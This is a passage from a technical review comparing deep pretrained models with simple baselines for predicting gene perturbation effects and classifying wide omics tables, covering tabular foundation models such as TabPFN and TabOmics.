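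The additive baseline cannot predict *interactions*, where a pair of genes has a different effect from the sum of the two genes' separate effects. The researchers found 5,035 of these among 124,000 combinations of gene pair and measured gene. They ranked each model's predictions by their distance from the additive expectation and counted how many of the top ones were real interactions. No model did better than the no-change baseline.

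The no-change baseline predicts some interactions correctly because most are *buffering*, which means the pair has a smaller effect than the sum of its two individual effects. If two activations each raise a gene by 2 units, the additive expectation is 4 and the no-change prediction is 0. An observed value of 3 then counts as a correctly predicted interaction, since 0 and 3 are both below 4. The deep models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted that a pair would have more than the summed effect, and they were seldom correct when they did.

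The second experiment predicted the effects of lowering single genes that were absent from training. It used three datasets, two from K562 cells and one from RPE1, a line of retinal cells, with between 24 and 210 test perturbations each. One baseline simply predicted the average of all the training perturbations. The other was a linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Here Y holds the average expression of each measured gene under each perturbation, and b is each gene's average over the perturbations. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers from a principal component analysis of the training data, and P describes each perturbation with the ten numbers for the gene it targets. Only W, a 10 × 10 table of weights, links G and P. None of the deep models consistently beat the linear model or even a prediction of the average, b. The researchers left out CPA, which cannot predict unseen perturbations,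 and scFoundation, which required genes missing from most of these data.

They then tested whether the pretrained models had learned something useful that their own output layers failed to use, by putting the gene descriptions from scGPT and scFoundation into the linear model as G. The resulting model beat the average but did not consistently beat the linear model with gene descriptions from the training data. Only a linear model whose P came from a separate perturbation dataset consistently beat all the others. That dataset came from the other cell line for two of the three test datasets, and from another set of K562 cells for the third. Pretraining therefore helped when the source data also came from perturbation experiments.

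The benchmark covers only four datasets, and the researchers mostly used the models' default settings and limited fine-tuning to three days. But they asked the models' developers to check the code, which makes serious misuse of the models less likely.

### Were the measures at fault?

In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) attribute the average's success to a flaw in the usual measures. Perturbed cells often differ from untreated cells in the same way whichever gene the experimenters changed, for example because the procedure stresses the cells. If this shared response accounts for half the variance of the changes in gene expression, always predicting the average gives a Pearson delta of about √0.5 ≈ 0.71 without any knowledge of the gene.

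Squared error has a different problem. Most perturbations alter few genes, so repeating the experiment can give a larger error than predicting no specific effect. Suppose that 25 of 8,192 genes change by one unit, and that each gene varies between cells with a standard deviation of 0.5. Predicting no specific effect gives a total squared error of 25. Repeating the experiment with 32 new cells would capture all 25 changes, but random variation would produce a total error of about 8,192 × 0.25/32 = 64. Mejia and colleagues found this in real data. On one dataset, using half of a perturbation's cells to predict the other half was less accurate than using the overall average.

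They proposed weighting each gene's error by how strongly that gene distinguishes the perturbation from the others, and retrained GEARS from scratch to minimize this weighted error. For gene pairs, its median weighted R², where 0 means no useful information, rose from −0.07 to 0.56. The gain was smaller on unseen single genes, where GEARS beat the average only for the 5% of perturbations that altered the most genes. The test on pairs did not include the additive baseline.

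Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, removed the shared response by measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead of the untreated cell. On the standard Pearson delta, predicting the average perturbed cell had beaten scGPT, GEARS and CPA on all ten datasets. With the new reference, every method scored low on unseen single genes, with fine-tuned scGPT marginally ahead. scGPT was also partly able to identify which perturbations make chromosomes unstable (AUROC 0.73), while the other methods were close to chance. It may have learned from pretraining which genes have related functions, though not enough to predict their detailed effects.

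In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues compared 13 measures on 14 datasets and kept those that clearly separate an uninformative prediction from a near-perfect one. On these measures, deep models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive one. Shift Bioscience, where Miller heads machine learning, has a stake in the question, as it presented the result as support for using such models to find drug targets.

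Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, replied that the alternatives also have flaws. Without the shared response, it is unclear what a good baseline would be. Scoring only the genes that changed most leaves out every gene that should have stayed the same, so a model isn't penalized for predicting false changes there. The weighted error only reduces this problem, because it gives those genes little weight.

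### Later tests

*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on six datasets, testing them on perturbations absent from training. It scored predictions only on the genes that had changed most, as critics of the earlier benchmark preferred. The table shows seven of the methods.

| Method | Uses pretraining on cells | Mean squared error | Correlation of changes |
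|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on gene-function annotations | no | 0.127 | 0.55 |
| Random forest on scFoundation's gene descriptions | yes | 0.118 | 0.52 |
| Average of training perturbations | no | 0.124 | 0.49 |
| Linear model of the kind above | no | 0.143 | 0.48 |
| Ridge regression on scFoundation's descriptions | yes | 0.123 | 0.46 |
| GEARS | no | 0.165 | 0.45 |
| Large Perturbation Model | no | 0.251 | 0.27 |

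A random forest using the pretrained descriptions had the lowest error of all. But annotations that biologists had already compiled gave a higher correlation, and the gap between the pretrained forest and the plain average was only 0.03. The researchers used default settings throughout, which may explain why the last row differs from the results in *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025). That paper introduced the model in the last row and reported that it outperformed its competitors in every setting tested.

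Results with more measures are no clearer. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) used 24 measures on 25 datasets and found that fine-tuned foundation models predict changes that are too similar to each other. As fine-tuning continued, scGPT's predictions moved towards the population average. PerturbNet, which is not a large pretrained transformer, was best at recovering the altered genes. In contrast, *CellMSA* (2026) reports that its pretrained cell descriptions outperform raw expression on a subset of 100 perturbations in four cell lines.

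In the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition, a model's rank depended heavily on the metric. LaPierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, describes entering a simple kernel ridge regression on averaged cells, which came 38th of more than 1,200 entries overall and first in correlation. Some leading teams openly gave their models names such as "Leaderboard Hacker". The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the dispute as unsettled and recommends choosing metrics by the intended use.

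### Why millions of cells can be few samples

If the task is to predict the effect of an untested gene, each tested gene is one sample. The largest K562 dataset in the comparison by Panagopoulos and colleagues has 299,694 perturbed cells but only 2,057 perturbations. Another has 183,097 cells but only 150 perturbations.

Measuring more cells makes the estimate of each effect more precise. If a gene varies between cells with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 cells has a standard error of 0.1, and the average of 10,000 cells has one of 0.01. But measuring more cells with gene A switched off does not show what happens when gene B is switched off.

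*The Delta Gap* (2026) estimates how well the known perturbations in one such dataset could predict the effects of untested ones. Using the true answer to pick the most similar training perturbations, then averaging their effects, would give a correlation of 0.59 with the true changes. Picking them using a trained network's predictions instead gave 0.21. The missing information is which tested gene an untested one resembles. A simple linear baseline again beat all the deep models in the comparison.

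Another limitation is that the pretraining cells are unperturbed. If gene A switches on gene B, cells with high levels of A also have high levels of B, so a network can learn to predict either gene from the other. Lowering A lowers B, but lowering B does not affect A. The correlation is the same in both directions, so training a network to predict hidden values cannot teach it which gene controls the other. Turbine's *Masked BERT-like Pretraining of Single-cell Foundation Models Does Not Improve Virtual Cells* (2025) also reports no benefit from this kind of pretraining.

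The same confusion about sample size affects the scoring. Many methods predict one average profile per perturbation, and the evaluation software copies it once per real cell before testing which genes changed. Panagopoulos and colleagues calculated that testing 100 copies against 100 untreated cells multiplies the test statistic by 7.6. Even the baseline that predicts no effect had "significant" changes in 69% of cases. One likely reason is that a gene that is zero in 90% of cells still has an average above zero, so every copy of the average ranks above 90% of the untreated cells.

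For diagnosis, the independent units are donors (see the effective number of samples, above), so pretraining on more cells does not add labelled cases.

### Pretraining on tumours

Bulk expression data, which average over all the cells in a tissue sample, have one row per patient. Pretraining on them therefore at least uses the same unit as the task. In 2024, Gross, Dauvin and colleagues, in *Robust Evaluation of Deep Learning-based Representation Methods*, tested this with *autoencoders*, networks that compress a sample into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the sample from it. They used about 5,000 genes and two tasks:

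- Survival in each of 11 cancers, with more than 400 patients per cancer. The pretraining data were 4,480 tumours of other types.
- Gene essentiality, meaning how much a cancer cell line needs a particular gene to survive. The data covered 893 cell lines and 1,223 genes, and the pretraining data were 10,736 tumours of 33 types.

They either kept the pretrained autoencoder fixed or fine-tuned it on the task's own samples, and compared both versions with an autoencoder trained from scratch. They counted one method as better only if it won on at least 75% of ten random splits. Pretraining brought no significant improvement on either task. For essentiality, the fixed version's overall correlation was within 0.25% of that of the autoencoder trained from scratch, and its correlation for single genes was within 5%. The fixed version had seen only tumours, so what it learned did transfer to cell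 lines, but it was no better than training on the 893 cell lines alone.

The failure to improve survival prediction is more surprising. By the formula above, we can recover only half of a moderately strong pattern's direction from about 320 training patients and 5,000 genes, but 94% from 4,480 tumours. Pretraining should have helped if survival depended on such patterns and the other cancers shared them. One of those conditions is probably false, or the survival labels are too noisy to show the benefit. Raw expression and principal components did as well as any deep method at predicting survival. Every method's output went into a small neural network, so the study does not show how well a penalised linear model would have done.

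Other evidence on small cohorts is mixed. Hanczar and colleagues, whose networks did worse than simpler methods with fewer than 300 samples, concluded that transfer can greatly improve a network trained on a small dataset in some cases. Part of that improvement may only close the gap with simpler methods. In the lung cancer study described earlier, pretraining on other tumour types only raised the performance of López-García and colleagues' fully connected network to about that of a support vector machine trained on the lung cancer patients alone. Pretraining has even less room to help in telling cancer types apart, since linear models trained from scratch already do this well.

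### What the source data must share with the task

Pretraining succeeded most clearly when the source data contained the kind of variation the task is about. Pretraining on perturbations in one cell line improved predictions of perturbations in another. Enformer also did much better on personal genomes when it was pretrained on the reference genome than when it started from random weights.

The source and target data must also be biologically similar. The linear model with perturbation descriptions from the other cell line was more accurate for genes that behaved alike in K562 and RPE1 cells. In the 2026 comparison on 25 datasets, predictions of known perturbations in new cell types were less accurate the more the two types' expression profiles differed, and no method handled these differences consistently. The network of Hanczar and colleagues also had difficulty transferring from patients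 to cell lines.

A pretrained model that expects a fixed list of genes is useless on a table that lacks most of them, as scFoundation was. Differences in scale matter too. In the survival study, autoencoders fine-tuned and rescaled to the target data had better average scores on almost every cancer than fixed ones scaled to the pretraining tumours.

Finally, the pretraining data must not contain the test samples. Most benchmarks and most pretraining data come from public tumour collections and cell atlases, so a model may have been pretrained on a test patient's expression profile. For survival prediction, Gross and colleagues avoided this by removing all 11 target cancers from the pretraining data.

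## Can pretraining on synthetic tables make up for few samples?

A network can also pretrain on synthetic tables, which contain no patient data. A program generates millions of random tables, and the network learns to predict missing labels in new ones. Such a network, called a *tabular foundation model*, needs no further training on a real dataset. It takes the labelled and unlabelled samples together as one input and predicts labels for the unlabelled ones, which is known as *in-context learning*. By late 2026, the best of these models predicted better than the elastic net on most wide benchmark tables, though often only slightly.

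### How a prior-fitted network learns

Most of these models are *prior-data fitted networks*. The "prior" is the program that generates the tables, because its settings determine which relationships between features and labels are common and which are rare. TabOmics, which López-García and colleagues released in November 2026, trained on 2.46 million synthetic tables. For each table:

1. The program draws a random graph of causes and effects. For every row, the starting points of the graph receive random values, and each later point applies a random function to the points that lead to it.
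2. Some points supply the columns of the table, and one supplies the label.
3. The program hides the labels of 10% to 70% of the rows.
4. The network predicts the hidden labels, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the error.

Each table comes from a new graph, so memorising one doesn't help with the next. The network can only improve by learning a general procedure for working out labels from labelled examples.

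Training pushes the network towards the best possible procedure, which weights every relationship that the program could have used to generate the table by how well it explains the labelled rows. Suppose that in every table the label copies one of two features, A or B, with 90% accuracy. In ten labelled rows, A matches the label nine times and B six times. The labels are 0.9³/0.1³ = 729 times as probable if they copy A than if they copy B, so the best prediction for a new row relies almost entirely on A.

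By the same reasoning, the right assumptions can reduce the number of samples needed for wide data. If the label matches one of 20,000 features 90% of the time and the rest are random, a model that assumes only one feature matters will typically give that feature more probability than all the others combined after about 27 labelled rows. Pretraining builds this assumption into the network without adding information to the rows.

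The network's weights stay fixed when it processes a real dataset, so it cannot use them to memorise 100 labels, as a network trained from scratch can. Chance correlations in the labelled rows it receives can still mislead it, and it can learn to discount them only if the synthetic tables contain enough irrelevant columns. Pretraining on synthetic tables also avoids a risk of pretraining on public archives, which may include test patients.

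### Attention between features and between rows

The transformers described earlier have trained vectors for each gene. A model for any table cannot have these, because its seventh column may be a gene in one table and a patient's age in the next. TabPFNv2 and TabOmics instead turn every cell of the table into a token, using one small layer that all cells share, and add a fixed random vector to mark the column. An extra column holds the labels, with a placeholder in the rows to predict. TabOmics passes this grid through 12 blocks, each with three steps:

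1. *Attention between features.* Each token gathers information from the other cells in its row and from the row's label.
2. *Attention between rows.* Each token then gathers information from cells of the same column, but only those in labelled rows. Unlabelled rows therefore cannot influence one another.
3. A small fully connected network processes each token separately.

In step 1, the token for a gene in a labelled patient's row can pick up that patient's diagnosis. In step 2, a new patient's token for the same gene draws most on the labelled patients with similar expression, and so picks up their diagnoses. In the next block, the new patient's label token collects this information from all the genes, and a final layer turns that token into class probabilities.

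TabOmics has 7.3 million weights regardless of the table's width, but its grid of tokens grows with the number of features. For 671 breast cancer patients with 57,133 features each, the grid has 38 million tokens of 192 numbers, and comparing every pair of features takes a lot of computation.

### Tables wider than the pretraining tables

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) and *TabPFN-3* give the sizes of table for which the developers of the TabPFN series built and tested each version.

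| Version | Released | Samples, up to | Features, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFNv2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3, large tables | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| TabPFN-3, wide tables | 2026 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Kolberg and colleagues tested models beyond these limits. For each of five cancers, the models predicted the subtype from the expression of all the genes. The table shows the AUROCs from five-fold cross-validation. TabPFN-Wide is their repaired version of TabPFNv2. RealMLP, the fully connected network with well-chosen default settings, was trained from scratch.

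| Model | Breast, 18,206 genes | Colon, 17,261 | Glioblastoma, 18,614 | Lower-grade glioma, 14,260 | Ovarian, 14,229 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.733 | 0.710 | 0.794 | 0.973 | 0.836 |
| TabICL | 0.937 | 0.828 | 0.898 | 0.973 | 0.883 |
| TabPFN-Wide | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Random forest | 0.967 | 0.911 | 0.954 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| XGBoost | 0.967 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.987 | 0.969 |
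| RealMLP | 0.966 | 0.932 | 0.960 | 0.991 | 0.970 |

On four of the five cancers, TabPFNv2 did far worse than models trained from scratch, and TabPFN-Wide closed the gap. But TabPFN-Wide's lead over the random forest on breast cancer is only 0.004, with a standard error of 0.012. Its largest lead, 0.022 on colon cancer, is also smaller than its standard error.

Part of the failure seems to come from how the researchers ran TabPFNv2. On the same breast cancer task, López-García and colleagues used a version that encodes one feature per token, and it reached an AUROC of 0.937 in a single pass and 0.972 when they averaged eight passes. TabPFN-Wide scored 0.969 and 0.980 respectively in the same test. It therefore still improves on TabPFNv2, but by much less than the jump from 0.733 to 0.971.

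### How to widen a synthetic table

Kolberg and colleagues did not train a new model. They started from the weights of TabPFNv2 and continued pretraining for 10,000 steps on synthetic tables with 40 to 400 rows. Each table began with 50 to 350 features, and the program then widened it to as many as 5,000:

1. Draw a probability p between 0 and 0.05 and a noise level between 0 and 1.
2. For each new numerical column, include each original numerical column with probability p, and add up the included columns with random weights.
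3. Add random noise in proportion to the noise level.
4. For each new categorical column, pick a few original categorical columns, and in each row copy the value of one of them at random.
5. Keep the original columns in half of the tables and drop them in the other half, then shuffle the columns.

If each of 100 original numerical columns has probability p = 0.02 of being included in a new column, a new column mixes two of them on average, and about 13% of the new columns include none and are pure noise. Two new columns share an original column only about 4% of the time, so most pairs are unrelated. At p = 0.05, they share one about 22% of the time. Setting p to 0.02 came closest to the correlations in real gene-expression data.

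The widened tables suit some molecular data better than others. Their thousands of columns are noisy mixtures of at most 350 original ones, so information about the label is often spread over many columns, much as a cancer subtype affects many genes. They are quite different from a table of independent features in which only one is relevant.

The maximum table width during pretraining made little difference. Models pretrained on tables of up to 1,500, 5,000 and 8,000 columns scored 0.951, 0.971 and 0.952, respectively, on breast cancer data. Pretraining on wide tables also did no visible harm on narrower ones, as TabPFN-Wide's AUROCs closely matched TabPFNv2's on 21 datasets with at most 500 features.

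### The genotype test

Kolberg and colleagues also used the simulated genotypes described earlier to predict a yes-or-no trait. As the number of irrelevant SNPs grew, TabPFN-Wide and XGBoost lost the least accuracy. The AUROC of TabICL, a pretrained model of a different design, quickly fell towards 0.5.

TabICL compresses each row into a few vectors before it compares rows. With tens of thousands of SNPs, this compression discards most of the information, which may include the few relevant SNPs. The researchers also tried the same widened tables on TabICL, but its performance did not improve. They could not tell whether its design or the synthetic tables were the cause.

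The paper describes no penalised linear baseline, which is a serious omission because linear models are the standard method for genotypes. The traits were also simulated.

### The state of the art in November 2026

López-García and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on wide data, with 46 classification tasks. Eleven are general wide datasets with 2,000 to 22,283 features, of which nine are biological and two contain text documents. The other 35 come from two collections of cancer data and use gene expression, copy numbers, methylation, microRNAs or all of these together. The table shows mean AUROCs. The pretrained models averaged their predictions over eight passes, most using a copy of the dataset with the columns reordered and the classes renumbered.

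| Model | 11 general datasets | 35 cancer tasks | All 46 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabOmics v2.5 | 0.946 | 0.941 | 0.943 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 0.948 | 0.940 | 0.942 |
| TabPFN-Wide | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.936 |
| TabPFNv2 | 0.941 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.912 | 0.926 | 0.923 |
| XGBoost | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.915 |
| Random forest | 0.927 | 0.910 | 0.914 |
| Elastic net | 0.936 | 0.902 | 0.910 |

TabOmics is small and took 2.4 days to pretrain from random weights on one graphics card. Most of its pretraining tables had at most 100 features. Only the last 60,000 tables came from the stages that used widening, and about 30% of those were widened, so fewer than 1% of all the pretraining tables were wide. The paper does not include a control model trained without widening, so it is unclear how much the wide tables contributed.

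The ranking of the top two, TabOmics and TabPFN-3.5, is uncertain. TabOmics had the higher AUROC on 32 of the 46 tasks, but the median difference was only 0.001. TabPFN-3.5 processes at most 768 features per pass, so eight passes cover about 6,000, and 29 of the tasks have more. Its developers recommend enough passes to cover every feature, which would take more than 50 on the widest tables. TabPFN-3.5 took a median of 3 seconds per fold, compared with 65 for TabOmics.

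In a first run of the benchmark during development, the model had trouble with sparse tables. A rare non-zero value can become about 30 after standardising, while values beyond 10 were rare in the synthetic tables. The researchers lowered the limit on standardised values from 100 to 10, developing the change on other datasets before running the benchmark again. The limit hardly matters for the final model, whose mean AUROC is 0.9406 with a limit of 10 and 0.9405 with a limit of 100.

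### How large is the lead over the elastic net?

The elastic net had the lowest average of the models in the table above, 0.033 behind TabOmics. On the 11 general datasets, it trailed TabOmics by only 0.010 and beat XGBoost, the random forest and TabICLv2. On GLI_85, its AUROC was 0.934 and TabOmics' was 0.945, a difference equivalent to ranking about 17 more of the 1,534 pairs of tumours correctly. On TOX_171, the elastic net was ahead by 0.001.

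Two tasks account for much of the gap between TabOmics and the elastic net on the cancer data, which shrinks from 0.033 to 0.020 without them. When predicting glioblastoma and ovarian cancer subtypes from copy numbers, the elastic net had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, the score of a model that sets every weight to zero. TabOmics reached 0.817 and 0.804. The elastic net failed on both tasks, but the researchers tried only five penalty strengths, and it might have scored above chance with a different one.

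Many of the gene-expression tasks also leave little room for improvement because the subtypes were defined from gene expression. The pretrained models had their clearest advantage on copy-number data, which do not define the labels.

Pretrained models can also learn relationships that a linear model cannot. The label in Madelon, a synthetic dataset set aside for development, depends on interactions between a few features. The elastic net scored 0.639 on Madelon, XGBoost 0.852, TabOmics 0.898 and TabPFN-3.5 0.970.

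The 46 tasks include at most 18 distinct groups of patients. The same patients appear in the gene-expression, methylation and combined tasks for a cancer, the general datasets include both ALLAML and its duplicate "leukemia", and the two cancer collections may overlap. TabOmics beat the elastic net on 41 tasks, but the paper's p-value, below 0.001, is calculated as if the tasks were independent, so it overstates the evidence.

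The researchers also dropped two tasks because of an apparent data error. Every model was near chance at predicting lower-grade glioma subtypes from methylation. In the other four cancers, patients with similar methylation tended to have similar gene expression, but in lower-grade glioma the correlation was −0.012, the same as after shuffling the patients.

The comparison is limited because its models trained from scratch include no fully connected network, and the researchers did not tune the random forest or XGBoost.

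### Fewer features per pass

Some pretrained models handle wide tables by processing only part of each one at a time. *TabPFN-3* takes 200 features per pass by default and, like TabICL, compresses each row before comparing rows. The developers tested it on six wide datasets with 102 to 322 samples and 1,117 to 22,215 features. It had the highest average score with 32 passes, which cover up to 6,400 features. With the same number of passes, a version of TabPFN-2.5 fine-tuned on real tables could do slightly better. The developers suggest this is because it takes 500 features per pass and alternates between attention within rows and attention between rows.

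Processing genes in subsets loses little if the label follows a pattern that thousands of genes share, since almost any 200 genes reflect it. If only one gene among 20,000 matters, a single pass has a 1% chance of including it. Even if 100 passes cover every gene once, 99 of the 100 averaged predictions contain no signal.

*GOTabPFN* (Habib, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) compresses the features. Much like the group's earlier model DynaTab, it orders the genes so that similar ones tend to be neighbours. It then cuts the ordered list into at most 512 segments and replaces each segment with its first principal component, a single number per patient. TabPFN-2.5, with its weights frozen, makes predictions from these numbers.

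GOTabPFN had the highest accuracy on all eight wide datasets from the DynaTab comparison, averaging 91.1%, compared with 88.7% for TabPFN-Wide, 84.4% for a fully connected network and 84.0% for the lasso. Habib and colleagues tuned the ordering and compression with 150 trials per dataset, whereas models that need no tuning ran with recommended settings. The lead was not always statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

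The evidence that the ordering helps comes mainly from a colon dataset of 62 patients. GOTabPFN classified 88.2% of them correctly, compared with 86.9% for plain TabPFN-2.5 and 84.2% for a version with the genes in random order. That is a difference of less than one patient from TabPFN-2.5 and about two and a half from the random-order version.

### Do attention scores find the right genes?

A model that gives every gene its own token can also rank genes. Kolberg and colleagues scored each gene by averaging the attention from the label tokens to that gene over all samples, heads and layers. For each of four cancers, they then searched the literature for the ten genes with the highest scores. They found direct links to the disease for nine of the ten genes in breast cancer, six in ovarian cancer, three in sarcoma and one in lower-grade glioma. The paper describes no such search for randomly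 chosen genes, so it is hard to say how many links would turn up by chance.

López-García and colleagues ran a stricter test on two breast cancer datasets labelled by PAM50 subtype, where the 50 genes that define the subtypes should rank highly. On average, TabOmics's top ten genes included 4.8 PAM50 genes in one dataset and 4.2 in the other, compared with 2.0 and 1.6 for the random forest and about 0.03 and 0.02 expected by chance. The attention scores therefore recover known genes when those genes determine the label, but this does not show that they would find unknown disease genes.

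The scores also produced useful short lists of genes. Logistic regression on the top 50 genes from TabOmics had an average AUROC of 0.955 across eight gene-expression tasks, compared with 0.953 on all genes and 0.884 on 50 random ones. The lists were not very stable, though. The top-100 lists from two training folds had about 51 genes in common, compared with about 76 for the F test, even though the folds shared most of their patients.

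Synthetic tables give a harder test because their relevant features are known. The tables had 50 labelled samples, three to seven relevant features and up to 30,000 features in total. TabOmics ranked a relevant feature above a random irrelevant one 83% to 86% of the time at every total number of features tested. With 30,000 features, more than 4,000 irrelevant features still rank above a relevant one on average, so TabOmics's scores alone cannot identify the relevant features.

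At 30,000 features, TabPFN-Wide ranked the features about as well as TabOmics, but its predictions were no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.484 compared with about 0.64 for TabOmics. At least for a sparse signal and 50 samples, this contradicts the claim by Kolberg and colleagues that TabPFN-Wide scales beyond 30,000 features regardless of noise.

### New hospitals and other untested cases

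All the wide benchmarks in this section split their samples at random, so they do not measure how well the models would work on patients from a new hospital or laboratory, where batch effects differ. Pretraining on synthetic tables may not prepare a network for these differences. The program that generated the TabOmics tables draws each row independently, so those tables have no hospitals, batches or families. *TabPFN-3* also trained on synthetic tables in which the data change over time or the test rows differ systematically from the labelled ones, but its tests on later data used tables with at least 100,000 rows and at most 200 features.

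The best evidence on how models handle new groups comes from ordinary tables. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets with 100 to a million training rows. For some datasets, it keeps all rows from one source, such as a hospital or country, on the same side of the split. Pretrained models did best on small datasets with random splits, but on the grouped datasets they fell behind tuned boosted trees and networks trained from scratch. Switching two grouped datasets to random splits changed the ranking of the models considerably.

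Data preparation may partly explain the result for grouped data. The researchers removed the column that identifies the group from some of these tables, and TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better when they skipped this kind of preparation.

BeyondArena also has a "high-dimensional" category, which means more than 100 columns, not more features than samples. Pretrained models trailed there too. However, 35% of those tables had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 4% of the others, and the number of columns had no significant effect once *Beyond IID* accounted for size and the other properties. Results from this category are therefore weak evidence about tables with 100 patients and 20,000 genes.

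The wide benchmarks also cover a narrow range of outcomes. In the cancer tasks of López-García and colleagues, models predict a tumour's type or subtype, not survival or response to treatment. Neither TabOmics nor TabPFN-Wide has a released version that predicts numbers, so researchers cannot yet use them to predict crop yields or feed efficiency. The genotype evidence is limited to simulated yes-or-no traits.
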